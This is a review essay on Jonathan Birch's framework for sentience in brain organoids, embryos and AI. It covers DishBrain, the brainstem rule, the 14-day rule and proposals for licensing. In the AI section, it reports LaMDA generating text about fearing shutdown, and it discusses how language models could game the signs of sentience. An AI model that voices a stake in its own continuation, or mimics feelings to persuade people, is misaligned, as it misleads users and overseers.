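Lancaster's group showed that organoid tissue can also make muscles contract. In *Cerebral organoids at the air-liquid interface generate diverse nerve tracts* (2018), Giandomenico, Mierau and colleagues placed slices of human organoid beside pieces of spinal column from mouse embryos, with the back muscles still attached. Within two to three weeks, nerve fibres from the organoid had grown into the mouse spinal cord and formed connections there. When the researchers stimulated the fibres electrically, the muscle contracted about 280 milliseconds later, a delay that suggests the signal crossed several connections. A stronger current produced a larger contraction, and cutting the fibres stopped the response.

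The muscle also twitched on its own when no organoid was attached, though more weakly and with less coordination. The experiment therefore shows that the connection worked, but the organoid had no sensory input. *Generation of Functional Human 3D Cortico-Motor Assembloids* describes a version made entirely from human cells, in which stimulating a cortical organoid activates a spinal organoid, which makes a ball of muscle contract.

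DishBrain, a system from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, added the missing input. It is a flat layer of about 800,000 cells on a chip, not an organoid. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected such layers, some from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells, to a simulation of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed.

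The design came from the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs less surprising. If the theory applied to these cells, they should come to fire in ways that avoided the unpredictable signal. With both mouse and human cells, rallies were longer in the next fifteen minutes than in the first five. Rallies did not get longer when the researchers replaced the cells with random noise or let the cells control the paddle without information about the ball. Nor did the cells improve when a miss was followed by silence or by no feedback at all. In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist outside the project, said the cells might have been responding to some aspect of the signals other than their predictability.

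The DishBrain paper's title was more controversial than its data. The researchers defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require any feeling. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty neuroscientists objected to the claim of "intelligent and sentient behavior". The DishBrain team replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) that they had meant the word in a technical, "deflationary" sense, and proposed that journals print glossaries. Kagan had already said that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. Birch strongly advises against the team's definition, because in animal law and bioethics "sentient" implies that a being can be harmed. Readers who know the word from those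 fields will think the team is claiming something it denies.

More seriously, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, on the makers' own scientific assumptions, DishBrain's design may risk creating artificial suffering. The training depends on a signal that the cells seem to learn to avoid, and in an animal such learning would be some evidence of sentience. But the cells have no midbrain or arousal system, and simple circuits can adjust to feedback without feeling anything. The question will persist, since Cortical Labs has built a successor, CL-1, and hopes to replace computer chips with living neurons.

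### Why behaviour and fetal age cannot settle the question

If an injured animal learns to give itself painkillers, that is some evidence that the injury feels bad. An organoid in a dish can't do anything like this, so the lack of such behaviour isn't evidence that it feels nothing. Even if researchers attached eyes and muscles, an organoid might fail a test only because it couldn't coordinate its movements. Conversely, as DishBrain shows, researchers can train tissue to do something that looks purposeful when there is little other reason to think it feels anything.

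Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu propose using fetal development as a guide. They consider it reasonably certain that an organoid has no consciousness until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, and see no need for extra regulation before then. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, are less confident, since some researchers think a fetus might feel pain from 12 weeks. They don't want a 12-week limit for organoids either, because they think estimates about fetuses are too uncertain to serve as the standard for anything else. They think scientists should look for markers of sentience in organoids directly, and use what they learn to improve policy on fetuses.

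Another problem with the comparison is that an organoid has no single fetal age. Trujillo's oldest organoids had bursts of activity timed somewhat like those of babies born in the third trimester, but they lacked a brainstem, which a fetus has much earlier. The same tissue would therefore fall above or below a 20-week limit depending on which feature was compared.

But the hope that organoids will teach us about fetuses seems optimistic. To know that some pattern in an organoid marks sentience, researchers would need independent evidence that organoids with the pattern can feel, and an organoid can't provide it. Birch's own rule relies on what neurologists have learned from injured human brains.

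### The brainstem rule

Birch starts from the claim, shared by all the positions he considers realistic, that a human brain cannot sustain sentience without a working midbrain. The reticular activating system, a network that projects to the thalamus and keeps the brain awake, is especially important. This is why a purely cortical organoid is not a candidate for sentience, but it does not establish what would make an organoid a candidate.

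Birch draws on the midbrain-centred theories of Merker and Panksepp, which he treats as realistic possibilities. If an organoid had a brainstem that regulated its arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles, at least one credible theory would imply that it could feel, and the cycles would be evidence that the relevant mechanisms were working. It would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility, however small the organoid was.

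Under Birch's twelfth proposal, the brainstem rule, a neural organoid is a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects itself to, a functioning brainstem that regulates arousal and leads to sleep-wake cycles. An artificial device would count as a brainstem if it did the same work, which includes registering bodily needs, ranking them and coordinating responses.

Birch treats meeting the rule as enough to make an organoid a sentience candidate, but this would not prove that it was sentient, since the midbrain theories may be false. He expects that there may be other routes to candidate status, so an organoid that fails to meet the rule could still be sentient.

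Birch imagines a future version of the mouse-muscle experiment in which scientists remove a whole living brainstem from a mouse and connect it to a human cortical organoid. Giandomenico's preparation does not meet the rule, because a spinal cord carries signals to muscles but doesn't regulate arousal. A mouse brainstem that merely survived in the dish would not meet it either, but the joined tissue would if recordings showed it moving between sleep and waking. Birch compares such a system to a child with hydranencephaly, who is born with a working brainstem but without most of the cortex. He counts the child as a sentience candidate too.

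If midbrain mechanisms are enough for feeling, a mouse brainstem that kept working in a dish would be a sentience candidate with or without a human organoid attached. The rule therefore also has implications for research on isolated animal tissue.

The joined tissue would less clearly meet Birch's full definition of a candidate, which also requires enough evidence to design precautions. We know roughly what hurts a mouse or a patient and what relieves their pain. Sleep-wake cycles in a brainstem in a dish would suggest that the system was awake at times, but would not indicate what was bad for it. Birch could answer that scientists can always decline to create such a system, a precaution that requires no knowledge of its needs. For an organoid that already existed, his other category, investigation priority, might fit better.

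### Is the missing brainstem enough reassurance?

Some critics think sceptics have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that today's organoids are conscious. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (2025) challenges ruling out consciousness alone when organoids keep acquiring other functions of a developing brain. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* (2024) cites work arguing that, on several theories of consciousness, existing organoids could be conscious. Even if they were, they might not be sentient in Birch's sense, because their experiences could be neutral rather than pleasant or unpleasant.

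In 2020 Birch and Browning proposed a broader test, recommending precautions for any organoid with a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate. Birch's later rule is based only on the brainstem. This is in tension with his treatment of fetuses, because the case for taking fetal pain seriously from 12 weeks depends largely on connections between the thalamus and the subplate. The two positions are compatible, since a fetus also has a developing brainstem. But if those connections count as credible evidence in a fetus, an organoid that combined thalamic and cortical tissue should at least be an investigation priority.

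Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini posed another challenge in 2020 by asking whether there could be "islands of awareness", conscious systems that receive no input from the world or a body and cannot act. Besides organoids, they discussed surgery for severe epilepsy that disconnects much of one hemisphere of the brain but leaves it in place with its blood supply. People have vivid dreams while largely cut off from their surroundings, so a lack of input and output cannot rule out experience.

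This is a good reply to sceptics who say that organoids can't be conscious because they have no body. It is a weaker objection to Birch's argument, because a dreamer still has a working brainstem. The disconnected hemisphere is a closer comparison. In 2025 Michele Colombo, Bayne, Seth, Massimini and others reported that in children who had undergone the operation, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake. People sometimes report dreams when woken from deep sleep, so slow waves do not rule out experience. Still, the finding supports Birch's view that cortex without its arousal system is a poor candidate for sentience, even when it is mature, human and well supplied with blood.

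### How close newer organoids come

Researchers are now assembling organoids into larger systems. *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids* (2024) describes two cerebral organoids joined by a bundle of nerve fibres, which produced more complex and intense rhythms than single organoids or organoids fused directly together. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford linked four organoids, modelling sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, into a version of the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn, triggered activity that travelled along this pathway. The same year Annie Kathuria's group at Johns Hopkins combined cortical, midbrain and hindbrain tissue with the beginnings of blood vessels.

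Pașca's system does not meet the rule because it has no brainstem, although it sounds the most alarming. Its thalamic tissue would have been enough to warrant precautions under the 2020 test. Kathuria's system comes closer to the rule because it includes tissue from the right region. But the presence of midbrain cells does not show that there is a functioning midbrain, and Lancaster's method was already producing such cells years earlier. Neither group has shown that its tissue regulates arousal. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026) still describes the network activity of organoids as immature and simplified, and notes that they lack the long-range inputs of a real brain.

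Laboratories could also miss the crucial sign, a daily cycle of sleep and waking. Trujillo's team recorded once a week, which is often enough to follow development over ten months but not to detect such a cycle. To apply the brainstem rule, researchers who grow midbrain tissue would have to record from it continuously for days.

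## Rules for research on embryos, organoids and AI

No British law limits how far a neural organoid may develop. Human embryos have had a legal limit since 1990, and Birch treats the history of that limit as an example of how not to settle such questions.

### The 14-day rule

When in vitro fertilisation (IVF) allowed scientists to keep human embryos alive in the laboratory, the US and UK governments each asked a committee whether the embryos could be used for research. Both committees chose a limit of 14 days after fertilisation, but for different reasons. The US committee thought an embryo would normally have finished implanting in the womb by then. The UK committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, based its limit on the primitive streak, a structure that appears at about 15 days and gives the embryo a head end and a foot end. Once the streak has appeared, the embryo can no longer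 split into identical twins in the normal way, and the committee's 1984 report concluded that the embryo's "individual development" begins at that point.

Birch reconstructs the committee's reasoning from three premises: an embryo has moral status if and only if it could be the first stage of an individual human being; identical twins begin no earlier than the moment they separate; and individuals always begin at the same stage, whether or not twinning occurs. He finds all three dubious. Both twins might, for instance, begin at conception and share the same cells for a while. He suspects that the committee settled on a compromise most members could accept and then looked for a principle to justify it. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes a more practical reason that Warnock later gave for a fixed number: "everyone can count up to 14". This is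 a good reason to have a clear limit, but it would support 20 days equally well.

The compromise of a 14-day limit has lasted about forty years. Birch thinks this is because it barely restricted scientists, since until 2016 nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. Once they could, calls for a 28-day limit began. He expects more such calls as techniques improve, each for an extension too small to alarm the public, until society has accepted a limit it would never have agreed to in one step.

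The Warnock committee also discussed a limit based on feeling. The neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, begins to close at 22 or 23 days, and the committee noted that a limit a few days earlier would exclude any possibility of pain. Birch considers even this much too cautious, because an embryo at that stage has no brainstem and no discernible response to injury. He argues that a newly closed neural tube cannot make an embryo a sentience candidate, since even a working spinal cord does not make a brain-dead adult one. His threshold for fetuses is about 12 weeks, and he thinks consistency requires the same threshold for embryos grown in a dish. In Proposal 11, he therefore states that if the main aim were to avoid research on human sentience candidates, a much later limit would still be proportionate. That limit would be far beyond what current techniques can reach.

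Birch does not propose that change. Many opponents of embryo research, especially in religious groups, believe that all human life is sacred, and evidence about sentience has no bearing on that belief. He considers this view reasonable and wants a public debate that gives its supporters a fair hearing. His framework can add only that anyone who defends the 14-day limit needs a reason other than the embryo's capacity to suffer.

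British law still sets the limit at 14 days, or at the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research, has recommended letting researchers apply case by case to continue for up to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* describes. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Under the Council's plan, any project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. Parliament would have to change the law for either plan to take effect.

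A 30-day limit would let scientists watch the neural tube close, the event that the Warnock committee associated with possible pain. On Birch's account this raises no question of sentience, so the argument is about the benefits of the research and the value of early human life. The Nuffield Council consulted the public before it decided. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the embryologist Norah Fogarty praises a citizens' summit of 110 people and the effort to include under-represented groups. This consultation was much closer to Birch's idea of a fair process than the Warnock committee was. But the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change. Birch's panels would face the same difficulty, since they too would depend on researchers to describe the benefits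 of the research.

In 2021, as Williams reported in *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated*, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) removed the 14-day limit from its recommendations, which guide good practice but do not override national law. Its 2025 update revised only the section on embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells to imitate embryos. The update expanded oversight of these models and, according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*, prohibited their use for ectogenesis (development outside the womb). The Nuffield Council has proposed a limit for embryo models that does depend on sentience. According to BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, it recommended that nobody develop a model capable of pain or awareness, if that ever becomes possible.

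### Bans or licences for organoids

A neural organoid could never become a baby, so beliefs about the sanctity of human life matter less in its case and the possibility of suffering matters more. Birch offers two options for organoids that are sentience candidates. Neither depends on his brainstem rule, so someone who prefers a different test could still adopt either.

Proposal 13 is a temporary or indefinite ban on creating the type of organoid that has become a sentience candidate. Birch does not consider this drastic, because researchers could still do much valuable work with simpler neural organoids, or with kidney and gut organoids. A ban on all organoid research would be excessive, since it would give no weight to the prospect of replacing animal experiments.

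Proposal 14 would permit the research, subject to ethical review and an analysis of harms and benefits. It is based on the UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA). Scientists whose work could make animals suffer need a licence under the Act, and a review board at their institution must approve the project. The board checks that the scientists have weighed the harms against the benefits and have considered how to replace animals, use fewer of them or reduce their suffering.

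The second option grew out of Birch and Browning's 2021 commentary on an article by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. They proposed bringing any organoid with neurological "warning signs" under ASPA itself. They answered the objection that this could delay medical advances by saying that people usually find the same argument unpersuasive when it concerns animals. Scientists could still make the case for a valuable experiment, and the law would stop them using a possibly sentient organoid where a simpler one would do. In the book, Birch keeps this mechanism but offers a ban as an alternative. He also suggests that a new statute modelled on ASPA might be politically easier than an amendment.

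Birch would like the same boards to review animal and organoid research. A board that reviewed only organoid research might reject a project and so lead the scientists to go back to using mice. He acknowledges that combined boards would need more members, wider expertise and more money.

Birch considers the oddity of putting human tissue under ASPA, a law about animals, a problem of wording that Parliament could solve by renaming the Act. But there is also a moral objection that human tissue, if it could suffer, should be protected like a person rather than a mouse. ASPA allows suffering when the benefit is large enough, whereas research ethics does not allow scientists to make people suffer without their consent, however useful the results. Birch can answer that being sentient and human in origin does not make something a person, as he argues about fetuses. That answer is consistent, but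 it will not satisfy anyone who thinks human origin matters in itself.

A practical problem seems harder to solve. Nobody knows what would be bad for an organoid with a working brainstem, so the board could list the benefits of the research but almost no harms. It could still ask whether simpler tissue would work, and this may be the most useful part of the proposal. If simpler tissue would not work, a ban avoids having to weigh the benefits against unknown harms.

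### What regulators have done about organoids

In the United States, one set of review boards protects human research subjects and another protects laboratory animals. Greely writes in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025) that organoids are "neither". The ISSCR's 2025 update did not change its 2021 organoid guidance. The ethicist Insoo Hyun, who worked on that guidance, told WVXU (2025) that the need for oversight had seemed less pressing at the time and that the group decided to wait and see.

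In November 2025, *The need for a global effort*, by Pașca and colleagues, called for a permanent international process to follow the field and offer guidance when needed. Greely and Pașca, whose laboratory built the pain pathway from four organoids, then gathered about seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policy-makers at Asilomar in California. Stanford's *Report from the 2025 Asilomar Conference* (2026) sets out principles for designing an oversight organisation and proposes next steps, but warns that effective international oversight will take sustained effort.

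Britain has made more progress on practical guidance. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published *Neural organoids*, a report on ethics and governance. In BioNews' *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, the chair of the report's working group accepts that organoids do not currently show the kind of complexity people associate with sentience. The group still wants funders, regulators, tissue banks and professional bodies to agree on what "sentience" means for organoids and which features should prompt closer attention. The British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2026) reports that a meeting in July agreed to set up an alliance to write this guidance. The alliance could consider criteria such as Birch's brainstem rule.

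The working group also wants the Home Office to update its guidance on putting human material into animals so that it covers organoid transplants. The host animal is clearly sentient already, and the question is whether the transplant changes what it needs. In their paper, Birch and Browning suggested that a cage that interests an ordinary rat might cause "agonising boredom" in a rat with a mind enhanced by human cortical tissue. They wanted reviewers to count ignorance of such needs as a risk in itself.

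For organoids in a dish, the Nuffield group prefers guidance now and asks government to prepare for statutory regulation later. This falls short of both of Birch's options, but neither would apply until an organoid became a sentience candidate. He worries that the law may not be ready when one does.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question for AI

Birch opens his chapters on AI by contrasting it with the medical cases. Kate Bainbridge and Jill Lawson could describe what had gone wrong, but software has no such witnesses, and people find its suffering easy to dismiss. He then argues mostly from animals, using the brains of insects, fish and mice as examples of what engineers might copy, and animal welfare law as his model for regulation. He does not compare AI with organoids, but a reader could, and the evidence is a good place to start.

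An organoid in a dish does nothing that an observer could interpret as pain, but a large language model, trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever a user writes, can produce moving descriptions of pain on request. In 2022 Google's model LaMDA generated text describing a fear of being switched off, and the engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its employment and data security policies.

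Birch calls the difficulty with such evidence the gaming problem. A system games the criteria for sentience if it reproduces certain signs because people accept them as evidence, without having the capacity those signs are meant to indicate. His example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London that shows pained expressions when trainee doctors press too hard. The expressions are not evidence of pain, because designers programmed the robot to imitate a human face. A language model can acquire the same ability without anyone intending to deceive, because its training text is full of information about how people describe feelings and which descriptions they believe.

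Any single sign of sentience is weak evidence, so researchers studying animals look for several at once. A fish has no information about what humans find convincing, so if it shows many different signs of pain, sentience is the best explanation. The same signs from a language model always have a second possible explanation, because the model does have that information. Birch imagines asking for an advertisement for a soldering iron and getting a plea about the model's misery instead. Even if this happened whatever the prompt, he would regard it as only weak evidence of sentience, because some instruction or training goal might have made such pleas useful.

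Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test to avoid this. It uses questions to check whether an AI system easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies, which they think come more naturally to a conscious being. The system must not have learned about consciousness from human writing. But a language model can't hold a conversation without training on far more text than anyone could check. Schneider later allowed systems with ordinary training to pass if they also processed information much as a conscious brain does. Birch replies that anyone who could establish that a system did so would no longer need the questions.

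For both organoids and language models, the useful evidence lies inside the system. For AI, Birch proposes looking for "deep computational markers", which are internal processes that a credible theory links to consciousness. According to one such theory, the global workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain compete to place information in a central workspace, which broadcasts it back to all of them. If researchers found that a model had developed such a workspace during training, Birch would count it as a sentience candidate. In December 2023 he classed language models as investigation priorities, because nobody could yet inspect them well enough to check for one.

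These markers have weaker support than the brainstem rule, which draws on evidence from injured patients. Applying a theory of the human brain to a computer also requires assuming computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for experience, whatever material carries them out. Birch considers this view a realistic possibility but is uneasy about its implications. A working group he joined in 2022–23 found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal global workspace, and the resulting program might be very simple. He admits that this could be a sign of immature theories rather than a reason to worry about the program.

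### Artificial brainstems and copied brains

The brainstem rule already includes a step towards AI, since an artificial device counts as a brainstem if it does the same work. Birch applies the same principle to emulation, which means reproducing in software everything a nervous system does. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, aims to emulate the 302 neurons of a tiny worm. In 2014 its developers connected an early version to a Lego robot, which stopped when something stimulated its "nose" sensor. Nobody has yet produced a full emulation, partly because a map of the connections between neurons does not show how strong those connections are or what happens inside each cell.

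Birch would treat a complete emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it showed the same behaviour that makes the living animal a candidate. The gaming problem would not arise, because the emulation would have learned nothing from human text. It would probably fail every test that depends on language, so people worried about chatbots could easily overlook it.

Unlike an emulation, which would contain no living tissue, an organoid connected to an artificial brainstem would still contain living human neurons. Someone who believes that experience depends on the biology of cells could therefore accept Birch's rule for organoids and reject his view of emulations.

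### Moratorium, licences and the run-ahead principle

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion" of suffering, with people producing vast numbers of miserable systems before anyone notices. Birch compares the risk to the fast-growing chickens of industrial farming, which would have been far easier to ban in the 1950s than to remove now.

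Birch takes seriously the proposal to ban research that knowingly risks creating sentient AI, but he cannot find a sensible scope for it. A ban on research with a clear route to sentience would cover brain emulations, artificially evolved nervous systems and simple programs that implement a theory of consciousness. It would miss the language models that started the public debate, and extending it to them would cover almost the whole AI industry. The word "knowingly" does not help, because most AI researchers do not believe they are taking this risk. They could still be reckless, just as a drunk driver who feels safe is reckless.

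Regulators could define a ban on organoids much more easily, because they could prohibit those with a working brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles. Such a ban might miss other routes to sentience, but inspectors would know what to look for, and most organoid research could continue.

For AI, Birch instead proposes the run-ahead principle (Proposal 25), under which regulation should go further than current technology requires and account for credible future developments. Birch and Browning had already made a similar recommendation for organoids, urging governments to prepare the law early because science moves faster than regulation. The Nuffield group makes much the same case for "anticipatory" regulation.

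The history of the 14-day rule suggests a difficulty with this principle. That rule also came long before the technology it restricted, and it was easy to accept while it prevented nothing. Once it began to limit research, researchers pressed to change it. A rule on sentient AI might face the same pressure, with much more money at stake. Birch would presumably answer that the public should take part from the start and review the rule regularly, which did not happen with embryos.

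Proposal 26 would require a licence for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing it if none existed. Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require:

- a written justification of the work, which an independent panel would assess;
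- immediate publication of any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal;
- openness about what the company is doing, including how many sentience candidates it is producing and of what kind.

Companies would probably object to the loss of secrecy. Birch points out that British scientists cannot experiment on sentient animals wholly in secret either, and that the panels who review their work must keep what they learn confidential. He concedes that the scope of the licence is as hard to define as that of Metzinger's proposal, but he thinks a broad rule does less damage when it requires less. This is a reasonable defence of the licence as a way to gather information. It is less convincing as a defence of the licence as protection for the AI system, because a panel with no reliable test for sentience could not tell a company when to stop, or what would make the system's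 existence better or worse.

### Where the comparison fails

Organoids consist of human cells, and researchers can compare their structures with those of brains they know to be conscious. AI shares no anatomy with us, and nothing in a language model corresponds to the midbrain in the way that organoid tissue can, so neither brain-injured patients nor fetuses provide a threshold for sentience in AI. Laboratories also grow organoids slowly and in limited numbers, while a company can copy software almost without limit. A mistake about whether AI is sentient could therefore cause far more suffering, or far more wasted concern, than the same mistake about organoids.

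Birch still warns about both errors. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that millions of users will wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots, and that AI might develop a form of consciousness very unlike ours. Efforts to prevent one mistake could encourage the other. For example, if companies assure users that conscious AI is impossible, fewer people will take research on the question seriously.

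The neuroscientist Lori Marino titled her 2026 commentary on Birch's précis *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*. If she is right, welfare rules for AI would protect nobody and could distract from animals that do suffer, a risk Birch also recognises. But his framework requires only that sentience be a realistic possibility. To exclude AI altogether, a critic has to show that computational functionalism is not a serious contender, which is harder than showing that it is probably false.
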